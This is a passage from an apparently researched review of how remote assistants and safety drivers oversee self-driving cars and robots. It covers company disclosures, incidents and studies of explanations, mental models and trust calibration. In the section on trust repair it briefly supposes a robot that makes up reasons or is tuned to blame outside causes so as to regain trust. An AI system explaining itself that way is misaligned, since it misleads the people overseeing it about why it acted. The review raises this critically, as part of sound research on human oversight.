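2. It sends a request, which may contain a question or a proposed plan.
3. An available assistant receives the request. Waymo's system picks someone with a certificate for that type of task.
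4. The assistant answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The software checks the advice against the current surroundings and then follows, delays or rejects it.

Waymo's remote assistants do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's software sometimes sends them a request even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers.

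Requests also change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, after the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, the share was about 6%. Assistants therefore can't rely for long on what they know about a vehicle's weak points.

### What is on the screen

The fullest public description of a screen comes from Waymo (2024). Its assistants can watch live feeds from the exterior cameras, rewind them, and look at a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it. The letters to Markey add a little about the other companies:

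| Company | View of the surroundings | What the vehicle has detected | What the vehicle intends or asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Live exterior cameras, with rewind | 3D picture of the scene | A question, such as whether a bus has active signals |
| Zoox | What the car "sees" and hears | Not described separately | The actions the car intends to take |
| Motional | Exterior cameras and sensors | "Situational context", with no details | A proposed plan |
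| Tesla | Video and audio | Not described | Not described |
| Aurora (trucks) | Not described | Not described | A request for help, with no details |

None of the seven letters mentions a display that shows assistants the reasons for a vehicle's choice. Such a display may still exist, since several companies withhold operational details as trade secrets. But the public evidence suggests that assistants get the vehicle's plan or its question and have to infer the reason.

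A 3D picture of detected objects helps the assistant find perception errors. If the camera shows a plastic bag and the 3D scene shows a solid obstacle there, the assistant knows why the car has stopped. The picture helps much less when the fault is in the planner. On the test track, the software had detected the cyclist correctly, so a 3D scene would have shown no error. To find the fault, the assistant would also have needed to see the planned path, which Zoox and Motional say they show and which Waymo's letter does not mention.

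A car's question can show the remote assistant part of the reason it is asking for help. For example, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" identifies the fact the car is uncertain about, but not the car's current estimate or what it will do after a "yes" or a "no".

### How many vehicles, and how much delay

Waymo has 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. This is a fleet average, since no assistant has a fixed set of cars. Waymo treats its actual ratios as confidential, and the other letters don't include the figures needed to calculate a ratio.

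Assistants who share requests as a pool don't have to watch many vehicles at once, which can overload a supervisor. But the vehicles have to wait when too many need help at once. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

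A Waymo representative told a city commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The representative declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), so it is impossible to tell how long the longest waits were.

Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately. An assistant who sees only the surroundings of one car might approve a path that is sensible for that car but makes the jam worse. An overview of the whole group, which Theodorou and colleagues suggested for robots, would help.

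Companies often describe delay in terms of *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects the figures that the companies provided:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from the Philippines | Not given |
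| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back to the car | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

When assistants only give advice, the variation in latency is probably a less serious risk than Markey's office considers it. A Waymo assistant takes seconds to answer, so another tenth of a second in transmission hardly matters, and the car stays in control while it waits. Aurora says its trucks should stay safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway.

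Latency matters far more when a person drives the vehicle remotely. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time, before the operator begins to react. Of the seven companies, only Tesla has assistants who take over the driving, and it gave no latency figure. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey.

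Sometimes a person at the scene has to move the car. When a Waymo car was in the way at a shooting, a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat. Turning off self-driving and driving the car into a garage took the officer nearly a minute, while in contact with the company. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

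### Why joining midway makes diagnosis harder

A safety driver has watched the approach, felt the braking begin and may have driven the same stretch an hour earlier, whereas a remote assistant typically starts with a car that has already slowed or stopped. By then, the event that caused the car to brake may be over. For example, a pedestrian may have stepped back from the kerb, or a lorry that was hiding a sign may have moved.

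Rewinding the video can recover some of this, but it takes time while the car is waiting and the scene is changing. Waymo evaluates its assistants on correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time is reasonable when a car is blocking a lane, but it gives an assistant a reason to answer from the current picture alone.

The request also narrows what the assistant looks for. An assistant who receives a request about a bus checks the bus and may pay little attention to a child walking behind the car.

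Safety drivers at the cone and the pickup zone could test their explanations by changing something and trying again. A remote assistant can't remove a cone, and after handling a request, a Waymo assistant returns to the pool and helps a different car. The assistant doesn't see how the same car behaves next time, and so has little chance to correct a wrong mental model. Training partly makes up for this, because Waymo's assistants practise on recordings of real events.

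A remote assistant may need an explanation of how a vehicle responds to advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. An assistant who hadn't noticed the cyclist might think the car had rejected the route or lost the connection.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 had initially stopped for it. According to the NTSB, the car was empty and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three other drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed on the Waymo car's side of the road before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed.

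Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor video delayed by latency is a likely explanation for the error, though Markey's office asks about both. The office is concerned about licences for staff in the Philippines, but this assistant worked in Michigan. Waymo's usual latency from the United States is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car set off. Colour blindness is also unlikely, since Waymo tests its assistants for it. A poor camera angle, a frozen picture or a hasty glance could each have caused the error, or the assistant may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not signalling. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary findings in March.

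The companies say their software rejects unsafe advice. This check works best for a suggested path, which the software can compare with the obstacles the car detects. A factual answer is harder to check because it concerns something the software could not determine with confidence.

The software can still weigh the answer against its own reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, and that the car is 95% sure the bus is signalling. After a "No", the odds that the bus is signalling are

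(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 2.1

The assistant's "No" lowers the car's estimate from 95% to about 68%, so the car should stay where it is and perhaps ask someone else. If the estimate had started at 60%, the same answer would have lowered it to 14%. Waymo wrote in its letter that the software decides whether to use advice, but did not explain how. An assistant who knew that the car's estimate was 95% would also have had a good reason to look again before typing "No".

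Assistants' errors may explain only some of these incidents. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 to correct software that could make them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a query into whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. To find the cause of each incident, investigators need to know what the car had detected, what question it sent, and what the assistant saw and answered.

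### Crashes while a person was driving remotely

Tesla's remote operators have crashed cars while driving them remotely. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. Electrek (2026) reports that the remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator took over after a request for navigation help and drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car had passengers.

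In both crashes, someone in the car with a direct view of the road handed control to a remote operator watching a video feed. Both happened below Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour. The limit made the crashes less severe, but it did not help the operators see or steer. A blind spot in the cameras, a delay in the video or a steering mistake would each need a different remedy.

In its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla did not answer the question about crashes in which remote assistance had played a part. Two such crashes became public in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports. Its report on a third crash, in Houston, was the first of its 22 reports on automated driving to list the driver as remote.

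### What experiments on similar tasks suggest

Motional's assistants judge plans that the car proposes. In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, transparency mostly improved decisions in this kind of task. This is a good argument for giving the assistants the car's reasons along with its plan, although none of the participants in the reviewed studies were assisting driverless cars.

In Robb and colleagues' work, operators could question their underwater vehicle, but the car companies describe no such tool. In Waymo's system, the car sends questions to a remote assistant, who answers them. This is quicker, but an assistant who finds a question odd has no documented way to ask what prompted it.

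Das and colleagues' household robot was easier to diagnose when its explanations included the context. A car could do the same with a message such as "Stopped: flashing red lights on bus, oncoming lane." An assistant could read this in about two seconds, and usually has that long while the car is stopped.

Such a message could also be wrong, so the remote assistant would still need the camera feed next to it, preferably starting a few seconds before the vehicle stopped.

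### What the rules require

The transparency standard IEEE 7001 comes closest to specifying what a supervisor should be able to inspect. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, level 1 for users requires a manual, level 2 interactive training, and level 3 a function that answers "why did you just do that?" The highest level, 5, requires a continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs. Waymo's training with recorded events resembles level 2, but the companies' letters don't describe a function like the one level 3 requires. The standard is voluntary, so the companies have no duty to provide one.

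The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. But most of the Act does not apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in vehicles under EU type approval. Instead, the Commission must take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new rules for these vehicles.

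Existing vehicle rules are more specific about what remote assistants must be able to see than about how vehicles must explain their decisions. Under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a vehicle whose safety concept includes a remote operator must have cameras that let the operator assess the situation inside and outside the vehicle. Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself in a safe state, propose possible manoeuvres to its human supervisor and supply the data needed to judge them. The supervisor then decides whether to allow one. The law does not require the vehicle to explain why it prefers a particular manoeuvre.

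The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. California regulates the training of remote operators, and an industry consortium published a best practice in 2023 that covers training and how assistants respond to requests. The inspection company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against that practice in 2025. The audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work was assistance or remote driving.

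In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Edward J. Markey called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators". All seven companies had refused to tell him how often assistants step in. Some political attention has gone to where assistants work, because Waymo employs about half of its assistants in the Philippines. Guthrie (2026) reports in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* that Bot Auto, which runs driverless trucks, will use assistants based in the United States. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, latency and qualifications, and require companies to report on their operations. The announcement does not mention what assistants should be able to see.

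## What supervisors understand after seeing the decision model

A rule about what assistants must be able to see would be useful only if seeing that information helped them understand the vehicle better. This is difficult to test because researchers have to infer a person's mental model from what the person says, chooses or predicts.

### How researchers measure understanding

Kenny and colleagues took their main tests from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, a collection of methods for judging whether an explanation has worked. Applied to the stop at the cone, the common methods might look like this:

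| Method | Example question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the closest explanation (the nearest-neighbour task) | Did the car stop for the cone, or for a vehicle that was not there? | The options can give the answer away, and with two of them a guess is right half the time |
| Predicting behaviour in a changed situation | What would the car do if someone removed the cone? | A right prediction can rest on a wrong reason |
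| Free description | Why did the car stop? | Somebody has to score the answers |
| Freezing the scene | What had the car registered, why did it stop, and what would it do without the cone? | It interrupts the task |

For example, someone who blamed a fault in the map would also have correctly predicted that the car would stop again without the cone. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier version of the collection, therefore recommends asking for a confidence rating and a written reason with every prediction.

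It also recommends using more than one method, because different methods can give different results. In one study it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong.

The last method in the table is the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT). According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of such methods, researchers stop the task at unpredictable moments and ask what the person perceives, understands and expects to happen next. They compare the answers with those of experts who know the whole situation.

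Kenny and colleagues used a version adapted to explanations of AI. Its perception questions concern the car's inputs rather than the road itself. Comprehension means knowing why the car is doing something, and projection means knowing what it would do if something changed.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking people how well they understand a machine is much easier, but their answers can be badly wrong, as with the R5 viewers who felt sure of the robot's objective. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts two similar findings. Rozenblit and Keil found that people thought they knew how zips and bicycles work until they had to explain them. Chromik and colleagues found that users who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

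Many studies still rely on such ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's ratings of their understanding and their trust. The people whose sense of understanding rose most also gained the most trust. But a supervisor also needs to know what the machine will do, and these ratings don't measure that.

### Replaying the test track

For their first participant study, Kenny and colleagues recruited nine experts (drivers, test engineers and test specialists at Motional) and, through a website for paid studies, 30 members of the public. To give them the same experience as the safety drivers on the private track, the researchers showed them front-camera recordings of the three surprising events: the stops near the pickup zone, beside the cone and in front of the cyclist.

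Participants first watched each recording without concept readings. They judged two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, rated their confidence and wrote down the reasons for their prediction. They then watched the same recording with the readings and answered again.

Mental models improved for 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts. The team defined improvement generously. It included gaining confidence in the right reason or losing confidence in the wrong one, so someone who still blamed the cone, but less firmly, counted as improved.

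The written answers changed in the same direction. Before seeing the readings, participants mostly gave the same wrong reasons as the safety drivers. Afterwards, their answers were closer to the true causes. A language model, GPT-5, judged which of each person's two answers was closer. The researchers adjusted its instructions using the experts' answers, then ran it once on the non-experts' answers, so they could not tune it to the results of this larger group.

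People whose mental models improved tended to make better predictions (p = 0.02 for experts and p < 0.001 for non-experts). The team scored each prediction by combining correctness with confidence. For example, if confidence ran from 0 to 100, a wrong prediction made with a confidence of 70 would score −70 and a right one made with a confidence of 60 would score +60, so a person who went from the first to the second would improve by 130 points. The written reasons also improved along with the predictions, although among experts the relationship was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

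This study had no group that watched the recordings twice without the readings, so some people may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again or because they had more time to look. The wording of the readings was also close to that of one of the options. A person who sees "Close to another vehicle" at a high percentage, and must choose between the pickup zone and the parked vehicles, can answer correctly without understanding much about the planner.

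An earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues, described in a 2024 version of the paper, partly answers the first objection. In an online study of 120 people, some saw the concept explanations and the others saw generic ones. Those who saw the concepts agreed much less with the driver's original mistaken belief, with a mean rating of 3.37 against 5.46. This is good evidence that the explanations can dislodge a wrong belief, though it doesn't show what people believed instead.

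### Freezing scenes from public roads

The second study in the 2026 paper used SAGAT and recordings from Las Vegas. It had 99 participants after the team excluded one person who failed the attention checks. Of these, 51 saw the concept readings. The other 48 saw the car's speed and steering, which gave them a similar amount to look at.

Each participant watched six surprising events, such as a car braking for something that was not there, and six ordinary ones. After each video the screen went blank and six yes-or-no questions appeared, four on perception, one on comprehension and one on projection.

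The researchers report the results as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means that the average person in the better group does better than about 84% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

| | Surprising events: d, with 95% confidence interval | Share of the control group below the average person with explanations | Ordinary events: d |
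|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 (0.86 to 1.72) | About 90% | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.41) | About 84% | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.01) | About 73% | −0.14 |

The percentages are rough because scores based on a handful of yes-or-no answers do not form a smooth curve. The effect size d also does not measure how many questions people answered correctly. But the effects for surprising events are large for this kind of research, and all three remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

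For ordinary events, no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no harm there. The comprehension result makes this less certain, because people who saw the concept readings scored half a standard deviation lower than those who saw speed and steering. The effect size and group sizes imply a p-value of about 0.012, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the corrected one, which is about 0.008 if the correction covers all six comparisons.

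A drop of this size could be chance. If it is real, one possible cause is that people who see a row of percentages look for a special reason when the car is just slowing down in traffic. Most driving is ordinary, so even a small loss there could matter, and a larger study should check whether the drop is real.

### Why projection gained least

The perception questions were the easiest to answer from the screen. A person can learn much of what the car has registered by reading the concept with the highest percentage. Comprehension also requires connecting that concept with the braking.

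To project what the car would do in a different scene, a supervisor needs a rule that links the scene to the car's actions. For example, predicting what the car would do if the parked vehicles were gone means assuming that the reading would fall and that the car would then drive on. The display supports neither assumption, because its scores describe only the present scene.

Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire. Each person answered 24 perception questions about surprising events but only six projection questions, and averaging more answers reduces random error, which makes d larger. The number of questions cannot explain why projection gained less than comprehension, which also had six, but the confidence intervals for those two overlap considerably, so their order is not firmly established.

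### What the replays leave out

A safety driver would probably absorb less than the study's participants did. Participants did not have to steer, check mirrors or decide whether to take over, and the readings were overlaid on the video of the road, so participants never had to look away from it. After the first video, they also knew that questions were coming.

A practical reason for using replays is that SAGAT requires interruptions, which are a problem in real traffic, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out. Interruptions are possible with slower machines. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), researchers froze a live task at three set moments, including when a remote-controlled car crossed the path of the robot that participants were working with. They asked three questions about the surroundings and three about the robot, including where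 it would go next. A similar test with a self-driving car would be feasible on a closed track.

The team also selected the events from about five hours of recordings. It picked two surprising scenes for each of three concepts, looking for scenes that resembled the events on the test track. The new recordings had no cyclists, so the team used scenes with pedestrians instead. The results therefore show how much the readings help in situations like these, but not how often such situations occur or how often the readings would be uninformative.

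The most serious limitation is that a person drove the car while CW-Net ran in the background. This was for safety, because the planner was experimental. The team chose moments when the driver happened to behave as the planner had on the track, for example by staying stopped beside parked vehicles. The questions treated the car as driving itself, but the concept scores did not affect the movements participants saw.

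This substitution is reasonable for testing whether people can use the display, because viewers could not see who was driving. But answers about why the car braked were "correct" only according to the researchers' account of the planner. Nobody could check a prediction by changing the scene and letting the car drive, as the team had done with the cone. The public-road study shows that people understood CW-Net's account and reasoned from it, while the evidence that the account is true comes from the track tests.

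The control group saw speed and steering, which describe how a car moves but not why, so almost any display that named a plausible cause might have done better. Kenny and colleagues wanted a general comparison between concept explanations and no explanation. Their result cannot show that percentages work better than a sentence or the planned path drawn on a map. It also cannot show that causal faithfulness mattered to the viewers, who would have read a post hoc percentage the same way.

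A supervisor can score well on SAGAT and still supervise poorly. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* reports doubts about whether such tests in driving measure awareness or the researchers' idea of what a driver should know. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found that people with greater awareness tend to perform tasks better, but the association is moderate and there are many exceptions.

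### Usable or useful?

Designers often choose between explanations by asking people which they like. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) tested whether the explanation people rate highest is also the one that helps them predict what a simulated car will do on a three-lane highway. The car's *policy*, the complete set of rules that determines what it does in each situation, was a small decision tree with eight possible outcomes.

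The study's 231 participants, recruited online, each watched a one-minute video of the car, then four short clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next few actions from five options. They then repeated the task with one of four explanations that contained the same rules: the tree itself, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program made of if-else statements.

The main score rewards people for being confident when they are right and penalises them for being confident when they are wrong:

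score = Σ (confidence after × result after) − Σ (confidence before × result before)

The sums run over the four clips. Confidence ranges from 0.2 to 1, and the result is +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Someone whose first prediction on a clip was wrong with confidence 0.6, and whose second was right with confidence 0.8, would gain 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points.

The tree helped most. People who had it got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than those with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those with the plain paragraph. Their score was 2.5 points higher than with the simplified text, and the program's score was 1.4 points higher. Since the rules were identical, the difference must come from the format. Readers can follow the tree from the top down the one branch that fits the current situation, but in the text they first have to find the relevant sentence.

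But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) and the program (p < 0.001). Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a trade-off between preference and performance. The evidence for this is limited in the tree's case, because the tree scored lower on only one of the survey's five scales. It was about as easy to use as the texts, and trust did not differ significantly between any of the formats. The program did worse on several scales, and one participant called it "functionally useless".

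The more experience participants had with computer science, the more the tree and the program helped them compared with the simplified text. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, so it is unclear how large the tree's advantage is for complete beginners.

Half the participants had seen the car crash at the end of the first video, and the other half had seen it reach a finish line, although the policy was the same. Those who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude towards the agent but predicted its actions just as well.

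The highway car's policy, unlike a real car's, fits on a page. Participants could also study the explanation at their own pace and rewatch the video. The results therefore apply best to a supervisor preparing for a shift, or to a robot whose plan is a small tree.

### Novices and experts

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on what happens when people have to read an explanation while they work. A person and a software-controlled helper had to build a house together in the game Minecraft. The helper followed small decision trees to collect and craft materials.

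Forty-eight people first watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions, stopping every two minutes to answer SAGAT questions about situation awareness. In one condition they got no explanation, in another a short phrase gave the helper's current decision, and in the third the screen showed its whole decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Neither explanation improved perception, because viewers could already see both players' screens. Both improved comprehension, but only the tree improved projection.

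This supports the idea that projection needs a rule. Like a concept reading, the short phrase describes the present case. The tree also contains the conditions under which the helper would do something else.

In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 people as they built the house. They classed 13 as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast each had built it alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation. They lost this advantage with the tree, even though viewers had learned the most from it in the first experiment. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the screen also showed the helper's estimate of what they were doing.

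Participants nevertheless rated the helper with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already knew well enough what a cooperative helper would do, so reading the explanation hindered them more than it helped.

Differences between the studies may explain why experts in the Motional study, unlike those in the Minecraft study, benefited about as much as everyone else. The Minecraft experts were skilled at the task but had no experience with the helper, while Motional's staff knew self-driving cars and watched recordings of three events chosen because they were surprising. The Motional participants also had no second task to slow them down. There were only nine of them, so the similarity between experts and non-experts is weak evidence. A fair test would have safety drivers use the readings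 while supervising, in both ordinary and surprising traffic.

### Teaching the rules beforehand

Teaching people the agent's policy in advance is another way to spare them from reading during work. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried a method from mathematics teaching in which pupils explain and correct a wrong solution. The thesis used two simple robots that moved on a grid. One, a taxi, had to deliver a package while weighing a detour against driving through mud. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features, so participants had to work out the penalty for each one.

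All 39 participants watched the robots take their best routes and then practised in new layouts. One group predicted the route, a second also explained its prediction, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes were based on mistakes people often made in earlier studies. Thirty participants returned a day or so later for a second test.

The data supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations gave more correct routes in the second test than in the first, while the control group gave fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Narayan nonetheless writes that the findings suggest better retention. With 8 to 12 people left in each group, the study could have missed a real benefit, but it provides little evidence of one.

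Its pilot tests are still useful. People often rated a practice question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed, which is another reason to distrust ratings of understanding. Its delayed test is also useful because it checks whether people remember what they learned, which the CW-Net studies did not. Kenny and colleagues questioned people straight after each video, so nobody knows whether a driver would remember the lesson on the next day's shift.

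### Causes, rules and limits

The evidence is strongest for people's understanding of why a car acted as it did in a particular scene. In both CW-Net studies, people could usually explain a car's odd behavior better after seeing the concept readings, although the readings sometimes came close to stating the answer.

There is less evidence that people learn general rules. A driver who has learned a rule should be able to predict where the car will stop on a road that is new to both. But the prediction questions changed only one thing in a scene that participants had just watched, and Tambwekar and Gombolay used the same clips before and after the explanation. Narayan tested people in new layouts and found no teaching method that clearly worked better than plain practice.

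*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) counts both knowing an agent's limits and being able to predict it as parts of a good mental model. The low reading for the cyclist pointed to such a limit, and the safety driver became more careful. However, the SAGAT results combine all three concepts, so they do not show how well people recognise that the planner is missing something.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* suggests asking people to imagine circumstances in which the system would go wrong, which could be one way to find out what supervisors understand. After the runs with the cyclist, a thoughtful driver might have wondered about people on scooters, for whom CW-Net has no concept.

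## How inspection changes trust and the judgement of competence

A driver who has learned that a planner ignores cyclists, and suspects that it ignores scooters too, still has to decide when to let the car carry on. Two drivers with the same correct mental model can differ in how readily they intervene, and a driver's feelings about the car can change without affecting what the driver does.

### Trust, reliance and competence

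*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals, although the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. *Reliance* is behaviour, which here means letting the agent proceed instead of intervening. Beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a driver may distrust a car but be too busy to take over. Neither trust nor reliance can therefore be reliably inferred from the other.

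A judgement of competence, meaning what the agent can and cannot do, is one of the beliefs at the start of this chain. Lee and See sort such beliefs into three kinds. *Performance* covers what the agent does and how reliably, *process* covers how it works, and *purpose* covers what its designers built it for. Most supervisors judge competence from performance, because that is what they see. A display of the decision model adds information about process, so a supervisor can estimate how the agent will perform on a road it has never driven. Trust based on only one kind of belief tends to be fragile, and trust declines when beliefs of different kinds contradict each other.

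Trust can be too high or too low. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. People avoid both mistakes when their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the agent can do.

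Lee and See add that trust should have good *resolution*, which means that it changes noticeably when the agent's capability does, and that it should be *specific* to a function and a moment. Suppose a planner handles 990 of 1,000 encounters with vehicles but none of 10 encounters with cyclists. It succeeds in 98% of all encounters, so a driver who expects it to succeed 98% of the time is calibrated on average but trusts it far too much around cyclists.

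### One hundred decisions

The difference between more trust and better supervision is easiest to see with numbers. In this invented example, an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The supervisor accepts or stops each one, first without a display and then with each of two displays:

| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 80 | 74 |
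| Wrong actions accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| All actions accepted | 92 | 100 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 88 |

A decision is correct if the supervisor accepts a right action or stops a wrong one. Without a display, the supervisor accepts 76 right actions and stops 4 wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions. Display A leads the supervisor to accept every action, including all 80 right ones, so the number of correct decisions is still 80. With display B, the supervisor accepts 74 right actions and stops 14 wrong ones, making 88 correct decisions.

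Display A produces the most reliance, and its user would probably also report the most trust, but supervision is no better than with no display. It is worse if accepting a wrong action does more harm than stopping a right one. If the first mistake does 10 units of harm and the second does 1, the total harm is 164 without a display, 200 with display A and 66 with display B. Display B is the best of the three, although it lowers reliance.

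With display B, the supervisor accepts 80% of the actions, which matches the agent's success rate. Someone who accepted 80 of 100 actions at random would match it too, but would on average accept 64 right actions and 16 wrong ones and make only 68 correct decisions. Researchers therefore need to count right and wrong actions separately. Without a display, the supervisor accepts 95% of the right actions and 80% of the wrong ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap is zero with display A and 62.5 points with display B.

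### How trust falls and recovers

Most studies measure trust once, at the end. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured it repeatedly while 38 people played a computer game in which they searched a burning building with a robot. The players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help. Half the players read only "I'm busy", while the others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, the robot was helping this person, unseen by the player, and returned after 30 seconds.

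| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason for the refusal hardly reduced the initial loss of trust. It did help trust recover as the players and the robot went on putting out fires together, and by the end trust was almost back to its earlier level (p = 0.026 for the difference between the groups). Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to being refused and only later consider the reason.

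The players also filled in a longer questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the group without a reason and by 5.79 points in the group with one. These falls are nearly the same size, so they are weaker evidence for explanation than Webb and colleagues suggest, who count the result in its favour because only the first fall was statistically significant (p = 0.047 against 0.090). Some of the difference during the game may also come from how curt "I'm busy" sounds.

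The players could not check the reason the robot gave, so a robot that made up an evacuation would presumably have regained just as much trust. They also had to keep relying on the robot because they needed it for some fires. The game therefore shows that their trust recovered, but not whether they would have relied on the robot if they had had a choice.

Other work on repairing trust gives reason to be suspicious of explanations that nobody can check. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained itself. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed outside causes for the failure and worst when it blamed its own lack of integrity. A developer who tuned explanations only to increase trust would therefore produce a robot that blames outside causes. However, Esterwood and Robert found that when a robot let people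 down several times, apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore trust fully.

Supervisors also differ in how their trust moves. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisor chose how widely the robots spread out, trading speed against the chance of detecting someone, and did subtractions on the side. Whenever their trust changed, they reported it in steps of 5 percentage points. The researchers then fitted a simple model to each person's reports:

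next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

Performance here is the recent rate of finding survivors compared with the longer-term rate. The model uses one set of values for A, B and G when the robots are doing better than expected and another when they are doing worse, so trust can rise and fall at different speeds. Earlier trust lasts longer when A is closer to 1.

About 59% of the supervisors reacted roughly symmetrically to good and bad spells. The researchers described another 33% as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it. In that group, A, the share of earlier trust kept at each update, was 0.988 in bad spells and 0.997 in good ones. Ignoring the other terms, 48% of the earlier trust would remain after 60 updates in a bad spell, compared with 84% in a good one. The remaining 8%, about four people, showed the opposite pattern.

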